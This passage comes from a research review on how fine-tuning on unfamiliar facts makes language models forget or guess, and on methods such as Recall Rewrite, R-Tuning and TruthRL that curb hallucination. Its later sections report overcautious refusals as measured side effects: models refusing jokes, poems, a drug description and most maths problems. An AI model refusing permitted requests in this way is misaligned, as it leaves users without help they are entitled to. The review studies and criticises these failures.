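To compare the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the small model the countries of invented places. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The training questions were otherwise the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

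Accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points when the model learned a million name-like places, but by 0 to 4 points when it learned random identifiers, however many there were. If the model had run out of capacity, a million identifiers should have lowered accuracy as much as a million names. The results were similar when invented countries or random labels replaced the real countries as answers, with name-like places lowering accuracy by 38 to 41 points and identifiers by about 4.

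They then made the names gradually less realistic by replacing one or two tokens with pieces of random identifiers. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each name was to those of real cities, using a score that is 1 for representations that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Each version of the model learned 10,000 places.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
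| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more a new name resembled real cities, the more the model forgot about real places. The similarities were measured in the model before fine-tuning, so they can't be a side effect of the forgetting.

### How Bergadena could change Milan

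Kaplan and colleagues explain this pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each possible answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$. The memory $W$ adds up one product for each stored fact, and the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is

$$s_y(x)=u_y^\top W k_x, \qquad W=\sum_{x'}u_{f(x')}k_{x'}^\top,$$

where $f(x')$ is the stored answer for $x'$. The model gives the answer with the highest score.

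One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" adds $\eta(u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u)\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top$ to $W$. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer direction, weighted by the model's current probabilities. For Milan, this changes the score of answer $y$ by

$$\eta\,\big\langle u_y,\;u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u\big\rangle\,\big\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\,k_{\text{Milan}}\big\rangle.$$

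The first bracket depends on the answers and the second on how much the two keys overlap. Suppose Milan scores 5 for Italy and 3 for Greece, and training raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 4 relative to Italy's. If both keys have length 1 and overlap by 0.6, Greece's score for Milan also rises by 2.4 relative to Italy's, and the model puts Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, the rise is only 0.4 and Milan stays in Italy. In practice each new fact has a much smaller effect, but the effects of many facts add up.

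New facts push Milan towards different countries, so their effects partly cancel and the total grows more slowly than the number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that

$$\Pr[\text{forget}]\approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the lead of the right answer before training, $d$ is the length of the keys, and $g$ is a decreasing function. $S$ is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old fact's key. A small lead makes a fact easier to lose, which fits the greater damage to partly known facts.

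The formula correctly orders the four kinds of name, but it can fail when the number of facts also changes. With the measured similarity of 0.45, a million identifiers give an $S$ of at least 200,000. Ten thousand recombined names give at most 10,000, because no overlap can exceed 1. The formula therefore predicts more harm from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. One possible reason is that the similarity scores include a component shared by all inputs, whose effects cancel when the new answers are spread evenly over countries. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as qualitative, and it would need a better measure of overlap to predict how much damage a given training set will do.

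Zucchet and colleagues provide some independent support, since their small models lost old facts when they trained on new people. When they fine-tuned a model on people it had rarely seen in pretraining, its accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70% without a similar collapse in what it already knew. Learning more about familiar subjects therefore seems much less harmful than learning about new ones. The formula may also explain why the collapse came before the models had learned much about the new people, since training steps are largest while a model is confidently wrong.

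### What the tests leave out

Kaplan and colleagues' measure, like Gekhman and colleagues' test, covers lost answers but not the new guesses that Schulman and Goldberg predicted. The measure doesn't change if fine-tuning makes a model invent a year for the village school when it would previously have admitted ignorance. Both explanations may therefore be right, with interference damaging old answers and a learned habit producing new guesses.

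Two studies provide some evidence about the second kind of error. Kang and colleagues' blind-guess experiments showed that the training answers to unfamiliar questions determine how a model responds to other unfamiliar questions. In *Stick to What You Know*, restricting training answers to claims that the base model could consistently recall made models better at declining questions on the UnknownBench benchmark. Interference with old facts would not obviously produce either result.

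Even for known facts, the test with invented places doesn't completely rule out a guessing habit. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the habit should form whatever the new places are called, because the model trains on equally many unknown facts either way. But a model can easily distinguish "Loc_fcfb46ee" from a city. It could learn to guess for identifiers and still recall facts about real places, and the habit might spread more to real places as the invented names became more realistic.

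The success of self-distillation doesn't show which explanation is right either, because a penalty on changed answers would limit a new guessing habit as well as interference. Changes inside the model somewhat favour interference, though a habit could also cause them. With name-like places, the internal representations of known places drifted by about 11% from their original directions, compared with 5% for both random identifiers and self-distillation.

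The wrong answers themselves would be more informative. If interference is the cause, the wrong answers for Milan should tend to be the countries of invented places with similar keys. A guessing habit should instead produce each wrong country according to its overall frequency in the training answers. Dang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, which similar names alone can't easily explain.

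### Shortcuts learned from weakly stored facts

Learning to guess can also keep a model from giving answers it has stored. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, propose that a model asked for someone's occupation can either recall facts about the person or take a shortcut and name a common occupation. If the model has poorly stored the facts it is trained on, the shortcut lowers the loss more than recall does. The model then learns to attend less to the person's name, even when it has stored facts about that person.

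The proof is for a transformer with a single layer. The model gets a stored fact wrong if its attention to the fact's subject is at most $c/F$, where $F$ is how strongly the model stores the fact and $c$ is a constant. Training on a weakly stored fact reduces attention to the subject in every question of the same type. The model therefore gets the most weakly stored facts wrong first, even though its memory of them has not changed.

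Ghosal and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were always "USA", "soccer" and "actor". One training set covered popular subjects and the other obscure ones, measured by Wikipedia page views. The test questions had other answers, so repeating the three from training could not help. The model trained on popular subjects answered 44.5% correctly and the model trained on obscure ones 37.4%. Prompting without fine-tuning reached 20.1%, so training on obscure facts still helped, but less. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap appeared when less popular ones were included. The model trained on obscure subjects also attended less to the subject's name.

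On a wider range of questions, training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the most popular half. Including some well-known facts in the training data is apparently enough to discourage the shortcut. This fits Dang and colleagues' finding that keeping some known facts of each kind prevents most of the harm.

Kaplan and colleagues' results seem to contradict this explanation, because attention-only training did little damage and feed-forward training alone reproduced the full loss. Attention patterns also stayed stable in Zucchet and colleagues' models. But half of Kaplan and colleagues' training facts were well known, which should counteract the shortcut, and their test facts were the least vulnerable to it. Both mechanisms could be real, with shortcuts mattering more when almost all the training facts are obscure. A closer test would be to train only the attention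 layers, using only obscure facts, and then ask the model about partly known ones.

### Stored but out of reach

When a model stops giving a correct answer, it may have lost the fact or just the ability to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured this difference in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually gave it when shown the passage just before it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly, two of which asked for the subject instead of the answer.

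GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests reasoning helps models find stored facts as well as guess.

The difficulty with rare facts was mainly recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited ones. It could directly recall 63.3% and 84.6% of those stored facts, respectively.

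Calderon and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, so their results don't show what happens to stored facts when a model is trained on unknown ones. But they show that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a fact is gone. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that interference may damage recall and leave the fact in place. Some of the "unknown" facts in earlier experiments may also have been stored but not recallable, even though none of the model's 170 answers was right. Fine-tuning on those facts would be closer to fine-tuning on Ghosal and colleagues' weakly stored facts than to teaching something new.

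### Guessing without unknown training facts

Some guessing begins in pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues' models at first predicted answers in proportion to how common they were, and became overconfident about unfamiliar people only when they began to learn about individuals. Kaplan and colleagues' memory formula suggests why. It gives every name a score for every answer, and an unfamiliar name overlaps with the names of people the model has learned about.

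Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining leads to false statements even if all the training text is true. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Let $r$ be the share of $N$ training examples that give a fact found nowhere else in the data. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{err}\ge r-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

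where $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million examples and $r=20\%$, a perfectly calibrated model is wrong at least 18% of the time. The idea goes back to Alan Turing: if many things have turned up exactly once in a sample, many others have probably not turned up at all.

A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but its $\delta$ will then be large. Developers could train models to do this after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it by rewarding guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They suggest that each question state a confidence threshold $t$, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a deduction of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. At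 $t=0.9$ the deduction is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

Either cause can operate even when the answers used for fine-tuning stay within what the model knows. A developer could match every training answer to the model's knowledge and still end up with a model that guesses, especially if later training rewards high scores on such tests.

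### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would measure lost answers and new guesses in the same model. It should start with a chatbot that already declines some questions, and record which questions it answers correctly and which it cannot answer. Copies of the chatbot would then train on equal numbers of questions about places:

- Invented places with realistic names, each with a country as the answer.
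- Places with random identifiers, also with countries.
- Real places whose countries the model already knows.
- Invented places with realistic names, with "I don't know" as the answer.

The third copy is the control that Pletenev and colleagues' experiment lacked. If training on unknown facts teaches a chatbot to guess, the first two copies should guess more often than the third when asked questions the original chatbot could not answer. Some of these questions should be about unfamiliar identifiers, in case the second copy learns to guess only about those. If interference causes the forgetting, the first copy should forget many more known facts than the second, and its wrong answers should tend to be the countries of invented places with similar-sounding names.

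For each lost answer, the researchers could test whether the model still stores the fact by showing it the start of a passage containing that fact, as Calderon and colleagues did. They could also repeat the training with self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues' teacher had already trained on 8,000 questions that all had answers, so it may have learned to answer every question. A model trained to stay close to such a teacher could keep its old facts and still invent a year for the village school.

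## Fitting training answers to what the model knows

One way to keep a model from learning to guess is to change its training answers so that they don't require facts it doesn't know. When questions ask for single facts, developers can drop the ones the model can't answer, which prevented much of the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. Long answers are harder to fix, because the model may know nine of the dozen claims in an answer but not the other three.

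### Using the model's own answers

Training answers that a model writes itself should mostly contain things it can already produce. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether this matters more than accuracy. They had the base version of Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents in the prompt. When the model wrote about other people as a test, 39% of its claims were correct from memory and 55% with documents. But a copy trained on the document-based biographies was less accurate from memory than a copy trained on the memory-based ones (35.7% of claims correct, against 37.9%).

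The gap was much wider with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Accuracy fell to 23.5% when the preferred biography was the one written with documents, and rose to 41.6% when both biographies came from memory and an automatic fact-checker chose the better one. The same model wrote all the biographies, so differences in style probably don't explain the gap.

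FLAME applies this to general training data. A model first sorts the prompts by whether they need factual answers. Those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, keep their human answers. For each factual prompt, the base model gets five similar prompts with human answers and writes ten answers of its own, which replace the original human answer.

With Llama 2 70B, this raised the share of correct facts in biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. The average biography had about one fewer correct fact and seven fewer errors, and an automatic judge rated the model's answers to general instructions about as good as before. The base model did better without fine-tuning, at 53.1%, when its prompt included a few example biographies.

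Because a model's own answers can be false, FLAME trains on false claims along with true ones. This weakness probably matters more for small models, which make more mistakes.

### Deleting uncertain claims

Another option is to keep the human answer and remove the parts the model is unsure about. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, used GPT-4o to split long answers into single claims. They estimated the base model's uncertainty about each claim from the probabilities it gave to the words. They then deleted the most uncertain quarter of the claims and had GPT-4o join the rest into a new answer.

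They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with a set of human-written answers full of obscure details. With the original answers, more training data made the model less truthful. As they raised the amount from 10% to 100% of the set, the share of true claims in its biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%, after only three passes over the data. With the uncertain claims removed, more data made the model more truthful. But GPT-4o rated its answers as less helpful, because the model had also learned to write rich answers from the obscure details.

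To avoid that loss, Wu and colleagues proposed UNIT, which leaves the answer intact and adds a list of its uncertain claims at the end. The trained models learned to list claims they were uncertain about, but the lists missed many false claims and included many true ones. They scored between 50.5% and 54.7% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. Even the best possible cut-off on the uncertainty measure would have reached only about 62%.

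### Keeping only what the model can recall

A more direct way to find out whether a model knows something is to ask it. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues do this in *Stick to What You Know* with a method called Recall Rewrite:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits a training answer into claims and picks out those that require factual knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each of these claims.
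3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. The claim stays if at least two questions yield a supporting answer and at most two yield a contradicting one.
6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the training answer without the other claims. If too little is left to answer the prompt, it writes a refusal.

Suppose a training answer contains the invented sentence "James Harvie designed the 31-metre lighthouse on Tarrow Island, which opened in 1887." It makes three claims, and the base model's answers might come out like this:

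| Claim | Questions with a supporting answer | Questions with a contradicting answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvie designed the lighthouse | 4 | 2 | Stays |
| It opened in 1887 | 2 | 3 | Goes |
| It is 31 metres tall | 1 | 0 | Goes |

One question about Harvie produced both a supporting and a contradicting answer, so it counts in both columns. The model too often gave other years for the opening. It never gave a wrong height, but most of its answers about height were vague, such as "It is one of the tallest on the coast." The new training answer reads "James Harvie designed the lighthouse on Tarrow Island."

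The rule is stricter than it looks. Suppose each answer independently has a probability $p$ of supporting the claim and otherwise contradicts it. To stay, the claim then needs two supporting answers to at least three of the five questions, so

$$\Pr[\text{stays}]=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^{2k}(1-p^2)^{5-k}.$$

Recall Rewrite has a 75% chance of keeping a claim that the model gets right 80% of the time, but only a 10% chance of keeping one that it gets right half the time. It therefore tends to discard half-known facts, although Gekhman and colleagues found that these made the best training data for short questions.

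Becker and colleagues applied the method to 3,468 prompts with human answers from Open Assistant, a public collection that FLAME also used. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall 79.4% of the factual claims. Some of the deleted claims were true and well known. For example, the method deleted the correct claim that dark matter makes up 85% of the matter in the universe because the model's figure was 27%, which is dark matter's share of all matter and energy combined.

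The questions sometimes test the wrong thing. One claim stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but the questions also asked for the city, and three answers got it wrong. The claim was removed, even though another claim in the same training answer had already established that the model knew the capital.

### Four methods on one model

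Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with FLAME, with the version of UNIT that deletes claims, and with their own method, Evidence Rewrite. Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's answer, as FLAME does, but checks each claim against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported ones. They trained Qwen 3 4B on each set of answers and asked for biographies of 500 people. The numbers of false claims in the table below are calculated from the two columns beside them.

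| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | False claims | Share supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT, deleting claims | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

FLAME did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, although it had helped Llama 2 70B. The improvement from Evidence Rewrite suggests that false claims in the model's own answers were part of the problem.

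UNIT gave the best result for a developer who wants to keep the model informative, because it removed about a third of the false claims and almost none of the supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the false claims but also half of the supported ones.

Much of Recall Rewrite's lead comes from not writing about obscure people. The standard model attempted 248 of the 252 biographies that Recall Rewrite refused, and in 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. Both models wrote about a different 248 people. On these, the standard model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, so 49% were true, while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, so 56% were true. Of the 20-point gap between the standard model's overall 36% and Recall Rewrite's 56%, about 12 points therefore come from skipping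 difficult people and about 8 from better answers about the rest.

Another run supports this reading. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of the 302 refusals in the training data, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's 45.1%. It also made about 2,000 fewer supported claims than UNIT. On a second test, with questions about 500 things such as products and places, the same model did slightly better than UNIT (82.8% against 81.2%, with standard training at 76.6%). Asking the model what it knows may therefore be only a little better than estimating its uncertainty from word probabilities, unless the training data also contain plenty of refusals.

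The biography test doesn't measure what the base model knew about each person, so it can't distinguish errors about facts the model lost during fine-tuning from guesses at facts it never knew. Refusals made a large difference when the person was obscure, which suggests that most of the errors they prevented were guesses.

### Varying only the share of known claims

The four methods differ in several ways, including the length and wording of the answers, so Becker and colleagues built three training sets from the same prompts and varied the share of factual claims that the base model could recall. Each set had 1,777 answers and the same 302 refusals. The results again cover 500 biographies.

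| Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training only on known claims clearly helped, but the results for 50% and 0% known claims barely differ. If the harm grew steadily with the share of unknown claims, as in Gekhman and colleagues' regression, the 50% result should be about halfway between the other two. Dang and colleagues found a different pattern, with accuracy dropping steeply only once most of the facts were unknown. However, their tests measured how often models lost correct answers to short questions, while these biographies probably contain many new guesses.

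The refusals offer a possible explanation. All three sets contained the same number of them, but the model learned to refuse frequently only from the set whose other answers stayed within what it knew. In the other two sets, many answers confidently stated unfamiliar facts, so unfamiliarity did not reliably indicate when to refuse. Kang and colleagues' randomly placed "I don't know" labels had a similar effect.

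This suggests that removing half of the unknown claims may achieve little. But the evidence comes from one small model and one dataset, and the answers also shrank from an average of 16.5 claims to 12.6 as the share of known claims fell.

### False refusals and the cost of checking

A model that refuses more often will also refuse questions it should answer. UnknownBench contains equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. In one part, the unanswerable questions are ordinary questions with a noun replaced by an invented word. The model trained with Recall Rewrite declined 79% of these, compared with 51% for standard fine-tuning. The reported precision and recall imply that it also declined about 47% of the answerable questions, compared with 24%. False refusals roughly doubled in the other two parts too, from about 12% to between 23% and 27%. Some of these refusals may be reasonable,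 since a small model may not know the answer to an answerable question.

Other refusals are plainly mistakes. Recall Rewrite refused to describe Lovenox, a blood thinner, although the standard model made 21 claims about it, all correct. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and riddles, which need few facts.

The model seems to have learned this from its training data. GPT-5 mini had turned 302 answers into refusals, and in 114 of those it had removed at most a quarter of the factual claims. Seven of the 114 had lost no claims. One of these was a correct deduction that someone who has eaten no food today has eaten no pizza. More than half of the 114 were answers containing computer code. Becker and colleagues suggest never allowing a refusal when no claim has been removed. This rule would be easy to add, but it would fix only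 the seven clearest cases.

Checking the training answers took 172.5 million input tokens and cost $43.98, or about 1.3 cents per prompt. At that rate, a million prompts would cost about $12,700, plus the computing time for the base model's own answers. About two thirds of the cost came from splitting answers into claims and writing questions. Developers could reuse those claims and questions for another base model, but they would have to repeat the rest of the work because models differ in their knowledge.

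### Labelling what the model doesn't know

Recall Rewrite leaves out unknown facts, whereas *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) labels them. The base model answers each training question once. If it is right, the training answer ends with "I am sure", and if it is wrong, with "I am unsure". The training answer keeps the correct answer in both cases, so the model still trains on facts it lacks, but it also learns to attach a warning to them. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

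Zhang and colleagues used average precision to measure whether the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On fact questions from subjects outside the training data, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters scored 77.3 when trained with the labels, compared with 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter version did worse with the labels, scoring 74.6 compared with 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. A single answer is also a crude test of knowledge, since the model may guess correctly or miss a fact it usually recalls.

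Replacing the whole answer can cause a more serious problem. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of R-Tuning that samples 256 answers to each question and replaces the training answer with "I don't know" if none is right. After training on factual questions, the model declined 91.3% of the school mathematics problems it was given and solved 2.4%, although the original model had solved 83.0%. It had apparently learned to decline questions in general, much as Recall Rewrite learned to refuse jokes.

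### Teaching the facts first

All of these methods remove or relabel facts that the model lacks. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, keep them and teach them to the model beforehand. Their method, Prereq-Tune, uses two sets of LoRA weights, or adapters:

1. Train the first adapter on plain statements of every fact in the training answers, each reworded several times.
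2. Freeze it, and train the second adapter on the answers themselves. The model now has all the facts, so the second adapter only has to learn how to use them in an answer.
3. Remove the first adapter before anyone uses the model.

The facts can even be invented, because removing the first adapter removes them too. Liu and colleagues made several first adapters, each with different facts about the same invented people. One might contain only a person's birth year and another only the birthplace. The second adapter had to produce a biography that matched the facts in whichever first adapter was present, so it could not succeed by memorising the biographies.

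They then tested whether the second adapter had learned to rely on the model's stored facts. They made two new first adapters with conflicting facts about people who weren't in the second adapter's training data. For example, someone might be an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. The model's answers matched the facts in whichever first adapter was in use about 95% of the time.

In biographies of real people, Llama 3 8B got 45.3% of its claims right with Prereq-Tune, compared with 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. The average biography shrank from about 21 claims to 16 but still had roughly seven correct ones, so Prereq-Tune seems to have removed errors without making the biographies much less informative. When Liu and colleagues trained on the invented biographies without the first stage, accuracy fell to 15.4%. This is some of the clearest evidence that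 accuracy suffers because the model lacks the facts in its training answers, and not just because of the answers' style.

Their test of FLAME agrees with that of Becker and colleagues: on the same 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 30.3%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

The gains were much smaller on short questions, where accuracy rose from 46.4% to 47.9%. Prereq-Tune can also train a model to abstain by leaving some invented facts out of the first adapter and using "I don't know" as the answer to questions about them. But the model still declined 33.6% of the real questions it could answer, only slightly less than the 35.5% declined by a model trained with R-Tuning's approach.

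### Softening the loss on factual words

The mildest change leaves the training answers as they are and weakens the push to copy doubtful facts. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, start from training data in which each sentence has a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1, with higher values for claims that have less support. If a sentence builds on a riskier earlier one, it takes on the earlier sentence's score. For a factual word to which the model gives probability $p$, the loss becomes

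$$-\log p-\lambda r\log(1-p).$$

The first part is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises high confidence. If both parts count each word equally, the total is lowest at $p=1/(1+\lambda r)$. With the recommended $\lambda=0.1$ and a risk of 0.5, this gives a probability of 95% instead of 100%, so the model still learns the doubtful fact but with slightly less confidence.

PRISM applies the penalty only if the word would still be the model's most likely word after its probability is multiplied by $1-r$, where $r$ is the word's risk. Words with the maximum risk of 1 never meet this condition, so PRISM doesn't penalize the most doubtful claims.

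The average over three factual tests rose slightly, from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen 3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen 3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger values of $\lambda$ did not help further. The tests supply reference texts, so they measure how faithfully a model uses a text more than whether it invents facts from memory. The risk scores come with the data and are the same for every model, so PRISM can't adjust for one model knowing a fact that another doesn't.

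### Rewarding abstention above error

Trainers who use reinforcement learning don't need to find out in advance what the model knows, because the model's own attempts show it. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. When wrong responses outnumber right ones, the average reward is negative, so "I don't know" scores above it and becomes more likely. It becomes less likely when right responses outnumber wrong ones.

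Wei and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows results on CRAG test questions that the model had to answer from memory.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT on the true answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scores −1 | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
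| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

TruthRL removed almost two thirds of the wrong answers and hardly any right ones. SFT with "I don't know" labels lost over a third of the right answers and removed far fewer wrong ones. The trade-off was less favourable with Qwen 2.5 7B, where TruthRL cut wrong answers from 48.1% to 8.7% but also cut right answers from 30.6% to 24.9%. With retrieved documents in the prompt, TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, the paper's headline result, and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%.

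TruthRL also led to less abstention on unrelated tasks. On the mathematics problems that a model trained with "I don't know" labels had learned to decline, the model trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

Developers can adjust how cautious the model becomes by changing the reward for abstaining. With documents in the prompt, raising this reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8% but increased abstention from 24.0% to 33.7%. Lowering it to −0.5 had the opposite effect.

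Wei and colleagues also tried labelling the questions the model couldn't answer before training and rewarding it for abstaining on those. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They suggest that fixed labels go out of date because the model's abilities change during training. If so, checking what the model knows only once, before SFT, has the same weakness.

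TruthRL had two advantages that developers won't always have. The model already declined 15% of questions, so there was some abstention to reward, and each question had a short answer that another model could mark. Reinforcement learning is harder with long answers. When Liu and colleagues applied Kang and colleagues' method to biographies, accuracy was 33.2%, almost the same as the 32.7% from SFT. They also report that Kang and colleagues' original model made only 2.7 claims per biography, so it avoided many errors by saying very little.

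Later stages of training can change a model's long answers, as the published checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 7B show. Becker and colleagues found that 30.7% of the claims in its biographies were supported after its developers' SFT, 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after reinforcement learning. Refusals rose from 9 out of 500 to 200 and then 229. Recall Rewrite used only SFT on the same base model and reached 47.3%, with 120 refusals. Nobody has yet tested whether a model trained this way would gain as much from DPO and reinforcement learning, or would just refuse more often.

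## Training weaker models on stronger models' reasoning

Showing a model the answer can teach it a fact it didn't know, but not a skill it lacks. Developers often train small models on the output of stronger ones anyway, because this output is cheap to collect and small models are cheap to run.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

Many early projects trained weaker models to imitate ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

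The models trained on ChatGPT's answers had mostly picked up its style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before this training and 81% of the time after it. A second answer from ChatGPT contained a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 rated the tone as authoritative in 57% of answers before the training and 98% after it. But the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 20% to 15%, compared with ChatGPT's 31%.

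The answer format may explain part of that drop, because the test requires an exact match and the training answers were conversational. Gudibande and colleagues also trained the model on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, and it scored 27%. Imitation could therefore help with one narrow task, but broad imitation didn't give the model ChatGPT's abilities. A larger base model helped much more than additional ChatGPT answers.

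These models were trained on ordinary chat. Developers now often train weaker models on worked solutions from stronger ones that reason at length. These solutions show more of how the stronger model reaches its answer.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse learner

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested whether small models benefit from such solutions. They trained ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to problems from the 7,500-problem training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. One comparison used long solutions from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and short ones from Qwen2.5 32B. The other used solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter one. Each comparison included only problems that both teachers had solved. The table gives average scores on five maths tests for seven of the learners.

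| Learner | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

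The smallest models did better with short solutions and a small teacher, and the largest did better with long solutions and a large teacher. Differences of less than a point mean little, because one more correct answer on the smallest test raises the average by about 0.7. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths had less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size, so a lack of maths knowledge may matter as well as size.

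Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the experiment and also measured each learner's score before training. In most cases, training had lowered the score. The table above therefore largely shows which solutions lowered scores the least. Scores fell less in runs with fewer training updates, so overtraining may be part of the cause.

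They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers did far better than the learners, and used every correct solution each teacher produced. Distillation now usually helped. On eight of the eleven tasks where it worked, the smallest learners did better with the weaker, 14-billion-parameter teacher than with the 72-billion-parameter one. The preference for short solutions now appeared on only two of ten tasks. When one teacher was much better than the other, its learners did at least as well as the other's, mainly because it supplied more correct solutions. These results are mostly from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

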